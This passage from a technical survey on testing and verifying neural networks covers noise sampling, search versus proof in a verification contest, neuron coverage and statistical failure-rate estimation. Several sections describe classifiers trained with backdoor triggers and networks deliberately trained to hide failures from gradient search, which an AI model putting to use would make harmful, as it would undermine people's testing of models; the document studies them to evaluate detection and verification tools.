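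Here the total size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. MuL2 uses only noise of the maximum permitted size, which excludes few of the permitted changes. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels and a limit of 4, about 86% of all permitted changes have a size above 3.99, because nearly all the volume of a ball in so many dimensions lies close to its surface.

The limits on pixel values matter much more. A black background pixel cannot become darker, but random noise would darken about half of the black pixels. Without a correction, every noisy digit the tool generated was an invalid image. Discarding the invalid images still wasted 98.5% of the samples. When MuL2 instead moved the invalid pixels to the nearest valid value, the number of failures it found in two hours on LeNet1, a small digit classifier, rose from 4,897 to 10,798. On the slightly larger LeNet5, with the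 same 1,000 pictures, it found 554.

Downing and Bultan also ran the tool on two full-size ImageNet classifiers, using 2,000 pictures and two hours for each classifier. It found 1,310 failures on ResNet50 and 909 on Inception-V3. The ResNet50 failures covered 132 of the 999,000 possible pairs of correct and wrong labels. On a Chinese street sign classifier with 98.08% accuracy, the tool found 390 noisy versions of a sign with an exclamation mark that the network classified as a crosswalk sign.

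These counts show that random noise can expose failures in large networks, but not how widespread the failures are. Most of them could come from a few fragile pictures. MuL2 found more failures than DeepRover, but this means little because DeepRover, a query-based attack, is designed to find one failure per picture and then move on. A tester checking whether the network can fail on a particular picture would still do better with a search guided by the score.

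A comparison with DeepConcolic, which combines runs of the network with symbolic reasoning, has a similar weakness. MuL2 found more failures than DeepConcolic in ten hours on a small digit classifier, even though it searched a smaller set of changes. But DeepConcolic counts any two nearby inputs with different labels as a failure, while MuL2 counts only label changes close to one of the original pictures.

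### Sampling first, then optimizing

SobolBox, the contest entrant that samples a network's outputs, follows the sampling with a directed search. It takes its starting points from a Sobol sequence, a list of points constructed to cover a space more evenly than random points do. The first eight points of a standard Sobol sequence, scaled to the input square of the two-neuron network, give outputs of at most 1.5, with the highest at (0.75, 0.75).

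If no sample breaks the property, SobolBox selects the regions with the highest and lowest outputs and searches them further. It first uses particle swarm optimization, in which a group of points moves through the input set, each drawn toward the best inputs found so far. A second method then improves the best results with small local steps. In the example, this would lead from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 1), where the output is 2. Finally, the tool uses Sign-OPT, an attack that needs only the model's final label, to look for counterexamples near the extremes.

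### Search against proof in the 2026 contest

The contest gives the best available comparison between search and full verification, and simple search came much closer to the state of the art in it than simple proof did. On the regular track, SuperSimple used PGD to find 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the 1,182 found by the winner, α,β-CROWN. SobolBox found 355. SuperSimple proved only 544 properties, 27% as many as the winner's 1,982.

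The totals hide large differences between benchmarks. This table gives the number of counterexamples that each tool found, with a dash where SobolBox did not take part:

| Networks | Inputs that may change | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 662 | 662 | 203 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 784 or 3,072 | 127 | 126 | – |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 33 | 33 | – |
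| TinyImageNet classifier | 9,408 | 38 | 35 | – |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| 3-SAT puzzles | 2 to 100 | 50 | 34 | 49 |
| Power grid models | 22 to 402 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| SoundnessBench | About 12,000 | 45 | 0 | – |

Nearly two thirds of SuperSimple's counterexamples came from the sentence classifiers, which are tiny. Excluding those, it found 345 counterexamples, 66% as many as the winner's 520. That percentage is probably the better summary, though even by that measure PGD did much better than simple bounding.

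PGD did almost as well as the winner on ordinary image classifiers. Sampling did better on ACAS Xu and on the logic puzzles. SobolBox has a special mode suited to the puzzles that tries only inputs of 0 and 1. Random puzzles with few clauses also tend to have many solutions, unlike the earlier example with a single solution among 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

SobolBox's low total is mostly due to the sentence classifiers, where each task had a limit of 20 seconds. On ACAS Xu, the tool typically took about 66 seconds when it found no violation, so it may have run out of time on the sentence classifiers. On the other ten benchmarks it entered, it found 152 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 165.

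Several features of the contest make the comparison less exact:

- **Entries.** The tools did not all produce results on the same benchmarks. Of the 175 counterexamples by which SuperSimple trailed the winner, 95 came from six benchmarks for which the published results list nothing from SuperSimple.
- **Errors.** SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect answers, all on the logic puzzles. The contest's count of errors covers false proofs as well as reported violations without a valid counterexample. SobolBox gave two, on image-generating networks. It found 10 of the 12 known violations there and probably declared the other two properties true.
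- **Selection.** The proposers of the vision transformer benchmark removed nearly all pictures on which PGD succeeded. For the power grid benchmark, the proposers adjusted the properties until a simple PGD attack found no violation. Both choices lower SuperSimple's count. From the vision transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team also removed pictures that basic CROWN bounds could prove, which lowers SuperSimple's number of proofs.
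- **Hardware.** SuperSimple and SobolBox ran on machines with 64 processors and no GPU, while the winner used a GPU. The machines cost the same, but the faster one for each tool may differ.

The power grid results also show why a tester should use more than one kind of search. These networks predict how to run an electricity grid, and their properties limit how far the predictions may violate physical and operating constraints. PGD found no violations, as expected from the selection. But SobolBox, which has no access to the networks' internals, found three of the six violations that α,β-CROWN found.

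### Counterexamples that gradient search misses

If no tool finds a counterexample to a property, the organisers usually cannot tell whether a reported proof is correct. To address this, the α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, a set of 60 tasks on two image-sized networks, one with shortcut connections. For some tasks, the team planted counterexamples that PGD and similar searches rarely find, so a verifier that reports a proof for one of these tasks must be wrong.

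*Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, the 2024 paper that inspired the benchmark, describes how to plant a counterexample. The researchers trained each network to give the wrong answer at a chosen input while resisting gradient attacks within the permitted range. The failure is then in a small region that the surrounding gradients do not lead to.

| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
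| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

Five tools each proved 14 properties, and α,β-CROWN returned a wrong answer or a counterexample for the remaining 46. This suggests that 14 of the properties are true and 46 are false. SuperSimple's search found no counterexample for any of those 46. SuperSimple correctly returned "unknown" for the tasks it could not prove, but a tester who took the failed searches as a sign of safety would have been wrong about all 46.

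Splitting the input set probably helps α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck succeed. Branch and bound removes the parts it can prove safe, so further search can concentrate on what is left. Neither SuperSimple nor a tester who only runs the model can narrow the set in this way.

SoundnessBench is an artificial test, and ordinary training does not deliberately hide failures, so it provides little evidence of how often PGD misses failures in practice. But an attacker who trains a model could hide a failure on purpose, and the benchmark shows that this can work against PGD.

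### Why verifiers search before they prove

Many verifiers, including NNV and SuperSimple, now search for failures before they try to prove anything. NNV runs the network on a fixed number of samples and starts its proof methods, from the roughest to the most exact, only if none of the samples breaks the property. Agate instead runs an attack and a proof attempt in parallel.

Searching first saves time because bounding can't prove a false property. Without a search, branch and bound would keep splitting until it reached a case containing a counterexample or ran out of time. A search can find one almost immediately, and if it finds nothing, the verifier has lost only a little time. For the first five ACAS Xu tasks with a violation, α,β-CROWN answered within half a second, while its proofs on the same benchmark generally took between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds. SobolBox answered three of the five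 within half a second but took over a minute on most properties it reported as true.

The two methods complemented each other on one benchmark, together settling all 62 tasks. Its networks predict from sensor data how long an aircraft part will last. The verifier CORA proved all 45 of the true properties but found none of the 17 counterexamples. SobolBox found all 17 counterexamples but reported only one property as true.

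### Encoding a small copy of the model

Some models cannot be encoded because their weights are private or because no verifier supports their parts. A tester can still train a small substitute, called a surrogate, on the model's answers and encode that. Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *MLCHECK*, developed a tool that does this:

1. The tool runs the real model on random inputs and records the answers.
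2. It trains a surrogate on these answers, either a decision tree or a small neural network. By default, the network has two hidden layers of ten neurons.
3. It writes the surrogate and the negation of the property as a formula and gives this to the SMT solver Z3.
4. If Z3 finds a counterexample, the tool runs the real model on that input. If the real model fails too, the input joins the list of failures.
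5. If the real model does not fail, the tool adds the input and the real answer to the training data. After several such cases it trains the surrogate again.

The surrogate does not have to be exact, because every counterexample is checked on the real model. Sharma and colleagues therefore limit the surrogate's weights to three decimal places, which makes the formula easier to solve.

The tool was tested on classifiers of handwritten digits that had been deliberately manipulated. Some of the training pictures had a false label, such as "4", and a trigger, which was a few pixels of fixed brightness in one corner. The property to test was that the classifier gives the false label to every picture with the trigger, so a counterexample is a picture with the trigger that gets a different label. The tests covered eight combinations of trigger and false label and two network designs, and each test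 was run 20 times.

Adaptive random testing, which spreads its test inputs widely, found a counterexample in every run for nine of the 16 combinations of trigger, label and network when the training data contained 1,000 manipulated pictures. With 10,000 manipulated pictures, counterexamples were rarer and adaptive random testing found none. MLCheck found one in every run of every test when it used a neural network as its surrogate. When it used a decision tree, it found one in at most 20% of the runs with 1,000 manipulated pictures and in none with 10,000.

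The solver has an advantage when a property restricts the inputs, because it receives the trigger as a constraint and proposes only inputs that contain it. Hypothesis, a general random-testing tool, produced no suitable picture and typically stopped after about 40 minutes. Sharma and colleagues suspect that it could not handle 100 inputs.

The real networks in these tests had 100 or 128 hidden neurons, fewer than the 300 that Reluplex could handle in 2017, so a tester with access to the weights could have encoded the networks directly. The experiments show that a surrogate can guide a search on small models, but they don't show whether a small surrogate can imitate a large image classifier well enough to be useful.

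A proof still applies only to the surrogate. For the two-neuron network, the straight-line function that fits best over the input square is x₁ + 2/3. Its highest value is about 1.67, so a solver would prove that this surrogate satisfies P2, which the real network violates. If the property had been y ≤ 1.6, the solver would have found a counterexample with x₁ near 1, and one run at (1, 0) would have confirmed that the real network fails there too.

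## Measuring how much of a model has been tested

A search can run a model thousands of times and still try only one kind of input. Software engineers check for this in ordinary programs with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests executes. Unexecuted lines may contain bugs, so low coverage is a reason to write more tests. Code coverage doesn't help with neural networks, because a network's program performs the same multiplications and additions for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017), the paper that introduced the tool of the same name, proposed counting the neurons that tests activate instead. For most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tried, a single random input executed every line of code but activated less than 10% of the neurons.

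### Counting active neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. If T is the set of test inputs, N the set of neurons and t a threshold that the tester chooses, then

coverage = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

Here out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, and the vertical bars mean the number of elements in a set.

In the two-neuron network from earlier sections, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), two tests with full coverage can miss a failure that one test with half the coverage finds. The input (0.5, 0.2) gives ReLU outputs of 0.7 and 0.3, so with a threshold of 0.5 it activates only the first neuron, and coverage is 50%. Adding the input (0.2, −0.5), with ReLU outputs of 0 and 0.7, raises coverage to 100%. Both inputs satisfy property P2 (y ≤ 1.9), since y is 1 for the first and 0.7 for the second. The input (1, 1)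 violates P2 with an output of 2, but it activates only the first neuron.

The result also depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured the coverage that unaltered test images achieved on eight networks, after rescaling each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1. Average coverage was 86% with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75.

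### How DeepXplore finds disagreements

A tester who generates new inputs usually doesn't know the right answers to them. DeepXplore avoids this problem by running several models built for the same task. If one driving network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. The tool works as follows:

1. It takes an unlabelled input on which all the models agree, such as a picture that they all call a car.
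2. It picks one model at random, whose answer it will try to change, and one neuron that no test has activated yet.
3. It computes the gradient of a joint objective that rewards both disagreement and a higher output from that neuron.
4. It adjusts the gradient so that the change is realistic, for example by using small black rectangles to imitate dirt on the lens.
5. It changes the input in that direction (gradient ascent) and repeats until the models disagree.

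If c is the original label, j the chosen model and n the chosen neuron, the joint objective is

(sum of Fₖ(x)[c] over all models k except j) − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that model k assigns to label c, and fₙ(x) is the neuron's output. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to balance the three parts. Suppose three models all give "car" a probability of 0.9, the neuron's output is 0, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.1. The objective is then 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a change leaves two models at 0.85, lowers the third to 0.3 and raises the neuron's output to 0.5, the objective rises to 1.45.

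Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs, driving footage, PDF files and Android apps. Starting from 2,000 inputs per dataset, DeepXplore found thousands of disagreements between networks, averaging about one per second on a laptop. One driving network correctly turned left on a bend, but on a slightly darker version of the same picture it turned right, into the guardrail. Retraining networks on the new inputs improved their accuracy by up to 3%. The method can't detect a mistake that all the models share, and it requires several models, which is a serious drawback when each one is expensive to train.

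The evidence for neuron coverage itself was weaker. DeepXplore's inputs had 34.4% higher coverage on average than the same number of random inputs. Pei and colleagues also found that two pictures of the same digit activated more neurons in common than two pictures of different digits, so coverage reflects variety to some extent. But neither result shows that tests with higher coverage find more failures, and they acknowledged that high coverage alone may not expose many errors.

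### Finer measures and fuzzing

Activating a neuron once is an easy requirement to meet, so researchers looked for stricter ones. In 2018, Lei Ma and colleagues published DeepGauge, a set of criteria that record how strongly each neuron responds. Other criteria consider groups of neurons. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, reviewed the main ones and worked out their costs. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, these costs are approximately:

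| Criterion | What the tests should do | Values to store |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Activate each neuron | 1,000 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Push each neuron above and below its range in training | 3,000 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | Reach each of 100 sections of each neuron's range in training | 102,000 |
| Neural coverage (NLC) | Make the neurons' outputs vary widely, alone and together | 1 million |
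| Combinations of three neurons | Produce every on/off combination of every three neurons | 1.3 billion |

Another approach, surprise adequacy, measures how unusual a test is. One version estimates how likely the network's activations on the test would be if the test came from the training data, and treats unlikely activations as surprising.

Finer criteria don't close the gap in the earlier example. One such criterion divides each ReLU's range, from 0 to 2, into four equal sections. The inputs (0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.85, 0.95), and the same three with x₂ made negative, reach all eight sections. Coverage is 100%, but the highest output is 1.8, so every test passes.

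Coverage can also guide a search for failures. A fuzzer is a program that makes random changes to inputs and looks for failures. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps every changed input that increases coverage and makes more changes to it. *TensorFuzz* (2018) describes what its developers believed was the first such tool for neural networks. According to *RobOT* (2021), DeepHunter also changes randomly selected inputs, but uses the DeepGauge criteria to guide its search.

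How well these fuzzers work depends on the task. TensorFuzz did well on ACAS Xu but not on the driving networks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that an earlier comparison, *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020), found DeepHunter less effective than PGD.

### Encoding only what one run fixes

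DeepConcolic combines running a network with a limited kind of symbolic encoding. Its name comes from "concolic" testing, a blend of "concrete" and "symbolic" that software engineers already used for ordinary programs. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, use the fact that once a network runs on an input, every ReLU is either on or off. This list of states is the input's activation pattern. To raise neuron coverage, the tool repeats these steps:

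1. It runs the network on the tests it has so far and finds the inactive neuron that came closest to activating, and the test on which this happened.
2. It writes a linear program in which all ReLUs in earlier layers keep the states they had on that test, but the chosen neuron switches on.
3. It solves for the input that meets these conditions with the smallest change to the original.
4. It runs the network on the new input and adds it to the tests if it is close enough to a picture that the network classifies correctly. If no suitable input exists, it tries another neuron or test.

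In the two-neuron network, PGD can't move from (−0.5, 0.1) because the gradient there is zero. The ReLU inputs are −0.4 and −0.6, so the first neuron is closer to switching on. The linear program finds the smallest change that makes that neuron's input, x₁ + x₂, positive, which leads to a point just beyond (−0.3, 0.3). The gradient there is not zero, so PGD can continue to (1, 1), which breaks P2.

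With the states fixed, the solver solves one linear program instead of checking exponentially many cases, but the answer covers only inputs that share those states. If the program has no solution, an input with different states might still activate the neuron. Sun and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input in a given region meets a requirement such as activating a given neuron is NP-complete. A tester who reaches 90% coverage therefore usually can't tell whether the other 10% of neurons need more tests or can never activate.

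Sun and colleagues applied the tool to two image classifiers, each with four convolutional layers. Judging by the layer sizes they list, the digit classifier has 0.3 to 0.7 million parameters and the CIFAR-10 classifier has 0.9 to 2.2 million, depending on how the convolutions handle image edges. Each has at least 50,000 ReLUs, compared with the 300 that Reluplex had handled a year earlier on a harder problem. Sun and colleagues tested only some of the neurons when they used criteria stricter than neuron coverage.

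DeepConcolic reached higher coverage than DeepXplore on both networks, but the comparison started each tool from a single picture, and Sun and colleagues themselves note that DeepXplore needs a larger set. Their results on failures are more informative:

| Network | Permitted change | Neuron coverage | Tests that changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Any pixel, by up to 0.3 | 97.89% | 9.69% |
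| Handwritten digits | Up to 100 pixels, by any amount | 97.24% | 0.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any pixel, by up to 0.3 | 89.59% | 0.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Up to 100 pixels, by any amount | 99.69% | 13.91% |

Two sets of tests on the digit network had almost the same coverage, but the proportion of failures was about 140 times as high in one set as in the other. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the 100-pixel tests came from a different optimisation method. Still, someone judging the sets only by coverage would have rated them equally good.

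### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this directly. They added a term to PGD and another gradient attack that rewards more even activation within a layer, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 sets of 100 images each for eight networks. They calculated the correlation between coverage and the attack's success rate for each combination of network, attack and threshold, using four thresholds.

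Only two of the 64 combinations showed a strong positive correlation, defined as at least 0.7, and 33 showed a negative one. The average success rate fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% at its highest weight. This fall doesn't count against coverage itself, because the more weight a search gives to coverage, the less it gives to causing a failure. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using coverage as a goal for a search than against using it to describe finished tests.

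Raising coverage also distorted the tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues began one experiment with 30 pictures of each digit, all of which the network classified correctly. After they raised coverage by about 40%, the network labelled 45% of the pictures "8". Pictures of eights activate more neurons than pictures of other digits, so making pictures look more like eights is an easy way to raise coverage. Images also tended to become less realistic. When the researchers ran DeepXplore and DeepTest, a tool for testing networks that drive cars, many driving scenes turned completely white but kept their original steering angles as the correct answers.

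They also question how useful full coverage would be. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single picture containing both activates both neurons and completes coverage, even though the model has not been tested on a vehicle alone or a sign alone. Many real neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars, which makes a count of active neurons even harder to interpret.

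*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier papers credited high coverage with finding failures that the adversarial search had probably found by itself. Yan and colleagues retrained models on inputs from DeepHunter and found that the models' quality did not improve in line with coverage.

### The case for keeping coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues leave open the possibility that neuron coverage is useful. They note that engineers rely on ordinary code coverage even though it, too, may not correlate with faults found. Coverage can reveal a gap in a set of tests even if it can't predict how many failures the tests will find. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that reports several coverage measures so that engineers can compare sets of tests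 and inspect what happens inside the network.

*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still relies on the comparison with ordinary software, where covering more statements makes tests more likely to find a problem. This comparison is the weakest part of the case for coverage testing, because a bug in a line of code can't appear until the line runs, but a network can fail through a new combination of neurons even if earlier tests have activated each of them many times.

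Other researchers agree that the original measure was too crude and have tried to replace it. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) takes into account how much different parts of a network matter. A newer criterion, causality-aware coverage, tests whether neurons in one layer affect those in the next. NLC, the "neural coverage" in the table above, adds up how much the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together.

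Adding tests can lower NLC, which is odd for a measure of coverage. If a neuron outputs 0 and 2 on two tests, the variance of its outputs is 1. A third test with an output of 1 reduces the variance to two thirds. A variant called NLC+ skips tests that would lower the total, but its result depends on the order of the tests. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews NLC, so even the newer criteria are still disputed.

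### Measuring variety from outside

A tester without access to activations can still measure how varied the tests are. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue that this is useful even when the internals are available, for two reasons. Measures based on a network's structure can take a lot of work, especially since engineers retrain models often, and combining them with measures that don't depend on the model gives more assurance than using either kind alone.

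One such method uses a learned model of the input data. A second network learns to compress typical inputs into a short list of numbers, and the tester divides the range of each number into sections. Coverage is the share of all combinations of sections, one per number, that the tests reach. Ten numbers with four sections each give 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. The same measure works for every version of the model under test, but it depends on how well the second network represents the inputs, and it doesn't indicate where the tested model is likely to fail. Some combinations may also correspond to no realistic input.

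Testers can also measure the diversity of the outputs. Harel-Canada and colleagues used a score from ecology called Pielou's evenness:

evenness = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_C ln p_C) / ln C

Here C is the number of labels and pₖ is the share of tests that receive label k. With two labels, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. The surplus of eights in their experiment, which neuron coverage rewarded, would lower this score.

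### Coverage in language models

Ren and colleagues applied seven coverage criteria to transformer language models, the largest being LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. A transformer uses the same neurons for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the researchers averaged each neuron's output over the whole text. This keeps the calculation manageable but could hide a strong response to a single token.

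Their main experiment tests whether higher coverage comes from new text or from wrong answers. They began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added slightly altered versions. These were either harmless variants, which the model classified the same way as the originals, or adversarial variants, which it classified differently. In one question, for example, changing "How" to "Htow" did not affect the classification, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did.

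Harmless and adversarial variants raised coverage by almost the same amount. For models that generate text one token at a time, such as LLaMA, neuron boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with harmless variants and 22.1 with adversarial ones. Ren and colleagues report an average difference across all measures and model types of 0.32% in their abstract and 0.28% in their results, while the rounded values they list average 0.23 percentage points. Though small, the difference was statistically significant in all three types of transformer for some criteria, including causality-aware coverage. Plain neuron coverage with a low threshold could not rise on BERT, an older language model, because the original texts had already activated every neuron.

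Using coverage to guide test generation slightly increased the number of adversarial texts, by 4.56% according to the abstract or 3.35% according to the introduction.

Coverage was better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 combinations of criterion and model type, it gave a satisfactory indication of how widely the texts were spread, and in 30 of the 33 it did the same for how evenly they represented the different labels. As of October 2026, this is the strongest evidence for using coverage on language models, but a tester can check whether the labels are balanced by counting them, without recording any activations.

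## Estimating failure rates from samples

Coverage measures how varied a set of tests is, not how often the model fails. To estimate the failure rate, a tester can draw inputs at random, run the model on each and count the failures. The count supports a guarantee such as "with 95% confidence, the model fails on fewer than one input in a thousand". The number of runs this takes depends on how rare the failures have to be, not on the size of the model.

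Verification treats a property as false if a single input breaks it. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso argue that this standard does not suit neural networks, because training is partly random and very unlikely to produce a network that is right on every input. They suggest stating a network's properties as probabilities, since a network that fails only on extremely unlikely inputs may be good enough.

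### What a test without failures supports

Suppose a model fails on a share r of its inputs. A random input passes with probability 1 − r, and n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. If n runs produce no failure, the 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The last column below again assumes that the image classifier VGG-16 takes 3.1 milliseconds per run.

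| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Time on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 0.3 seconds |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 seconds |
| 3 million | One in a million | 2.6 hours |
| 3 billion | One in a billion | 108 days |

The formula contains neither the number of neurons nor the number of input values. A larger model only makes each run longer.

In the two-neuron network from earlier sections, property P2 (y ≤ 1.9) fails on 2.56% of the input square. The probability that 100 uniformly random inputs all miss the failures is 0.9744¹⁰⁰, or 7.5%. A tester who found no failures in those 100 runs would report an upper limit of 2.95%, which is still above the true rate. If the tester finds failures, the binomial distribution gives a higher limit. For 3,000 runs, the limit is 0.1% with no failures, 0.16% with one, and 0.21% with two.

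If ln δ / ln R sampled inputs all pass, a tester can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that at least a share R of all inputs passes. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to map where a network satisfies a property. Its program, RF-ProVe, trains decision trees on sampled inputs to divide the input space into boxes. The program needs 459 samples from a box, all passing, to accept the box with 99% confidence that at least 99% of it satisfies the property.

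If a box already contains that many passing training samples, RF-ProVe accepts it without drawing new ones. This weakens the guarantee because the formula assumes that the tester chooses the box before sampling, but the decision tree used the training samples to place the box's edges to keep failures out.

Levy and Perl cite an aviation standard of at most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for a critical function such as flight control, and propose the same limit for a network that detects pedestrians for automatic braking. But their test compares this hourly limit with the share of images the network gets wrong. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces 108,000 per hour, so if every wrong image counted as a failure, the limit per image would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴. Testing VGG-16 against that limit by plain counting would take about 30,000 years.

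### Reaching rare failures in stages

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate much smaller rates with multilevel splitting, a technique that dates from 1951. It replaces one rare event with a series of common ones:

1. Draw N inputs at random and score how close each one comes to a failure.
2. Set a level that only the closest 10% reach.
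3. Discard the other inputs, and copy the remaining ones at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. This spreads the copies over the inputs above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2, with a higher level each time, until the level reaches an actual failure. Then multiply the shares that passed each level.

For P2, the output y can serve as the score. It exceeds about 1.63 on 10% of the input square, and exceeds 1.9 on 25.6% of that part. The failure rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.256 = 2.56%.

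A rate of one in ten billion takes ten such levels. Webb and colleagues typically used 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per level, or about 100 million runs for ten levels. Plain sampling would need ten billion runs on average to find one failure, and far more to estimate the rate accurately.

One test of multilevel splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Verifiers had already proved or disproved 500 properties of this network, of which 172 were false. Multilevel splitting found a counterexample to every false property, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property and found no counterexample for eight of the 172, even with ten billion samples each.

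Both methods estimated a rate of zero for all 328 true properties. In multilevel splitting, zero means only that the estimate fell below a preset minimum. Without a minimum, the program would keep raising the level forever on a true property. In a later experiment, Webb and colleagues set the minimum to e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

The method also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, while five million plain samples took about an hour. The two methods agreed where failures were common enough to measure with both.

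Any failure that multilevel splitting finds is a valid counterexample, but the estimated failure rate has no guaranteed error bound, because many copies descend from the same input and the random steps may not spread them far enough. The method also needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to a failure. In a network with planted counterexamples, like those in SoundnessBench, the copies would probably gather away from them.

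### Testing against a limit

Sometimes a tester only needs to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool for this. The tester chooses a limit θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. The tool should answer "yes" if the true rate is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. If the rate is between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

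PROVERO saves runs by starting with easy comparisons. To tell a rate of at most θ₁ from one above θ₂, it uses

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

runs. At 99% confidence, a single test needs 93 runs to tell 0% from 10%, but about 4.6 million to tell 10% from 10.1%. The tool therefore tests widely separated rates first, on both sides of the limit, and halves the gap only if the result is unclear. It also makes each test stricter, so that the total probability of error stays below δ. For a limit of 10%, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and a true rate of 30%, Baluta and colleagues report that it needs 4,246 runs. Estimating the rate directly would take over 55 million by their formula.

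PROVERO gave a definite answer in more than 95% of cases on 33 small classifiers of handwritten digits, and in more than 98% on five large ImageNet classifiers, including VGG-16 and ResNet50. The verifier ERAN timed out on all five large networks, although newer verifiers can prove properties of VGG-16.

Two details make these results less impressive. First, with both the limit and the tolerance at 0.1%, testing VGG-16 took about 737,000 runs per picture. That is 74 times fewer than direct estimation, but a standard binomial test can tell 0.1% from 0.2% with about 35,000 runs and less than a 1% chance of error in either direction. Second, the permitted changes to the ImageNet pictures were tiny. Spread evenly over VGG-16's 150,528 input values, the largest permitted change would alter each value by less than a twentieth of a grey level, and random changes that small will rarely alter a label.

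For each picture, Baluta and colleagues measured how large the permitted change could become before more than about 0.1% of random changes altered the label. They compared this with the smallest change that a gradient attack needed to alter the label. With 25 pictures per network, the correlation between the two measurements averaged 0.86 for PGD and 0.84 for another attack across all the networks. Random sampling can therefore indicate which pictures are relatively fragile, even without access to gradients.

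### Fitting a curve to the scores

RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, also aims to estimate rare failures, but from a few hundred to a few thousand runs. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, make up for the missing failures with an assumption about the shape of the data. The method has four steps:

1. **Sampling.** It makes random changes to one correctly classified picture, none larger than a chosen limit.
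2. **Scoring.** It runs the network on each changed picture and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label.
3. **Normalization.** It applies the Anderson–Darling test, which checks whether data fit a normal distribution, or bell curve. If the scores don't fit, it replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, choosing λ to make the result as close to normal as possible, and tests again. This is the Box-Cox transformation. If the scores still don't fit, RoMA returns no estimate.
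4. **Extrapolation.** It calculates the mean and standard deviation, and reads off the curve how often a score would exceed a threshold, such as 60% confidence in a wrong label.

In one example with 10,000 changed pictures, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so under a normal curve about 4% of random changes should cause a confident mistake. A tester could have found this rate by counting, since about 400 of the pictures would be failures. The curve is useful only when the sample contains few or no failures, but then there are too few to confirm that the curve is right.

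The two-neuron network's outputs over the input square have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.62. A normal curve with these values puts the failure rate of P2 at 2.4%, close to the true 2.56%. For P1 (y ≤ 2.5), it gives 0.16%, although P1 never fails. RoMA's normality test would reject the normal fit here, because a quarter of the outputs are exactly 0.

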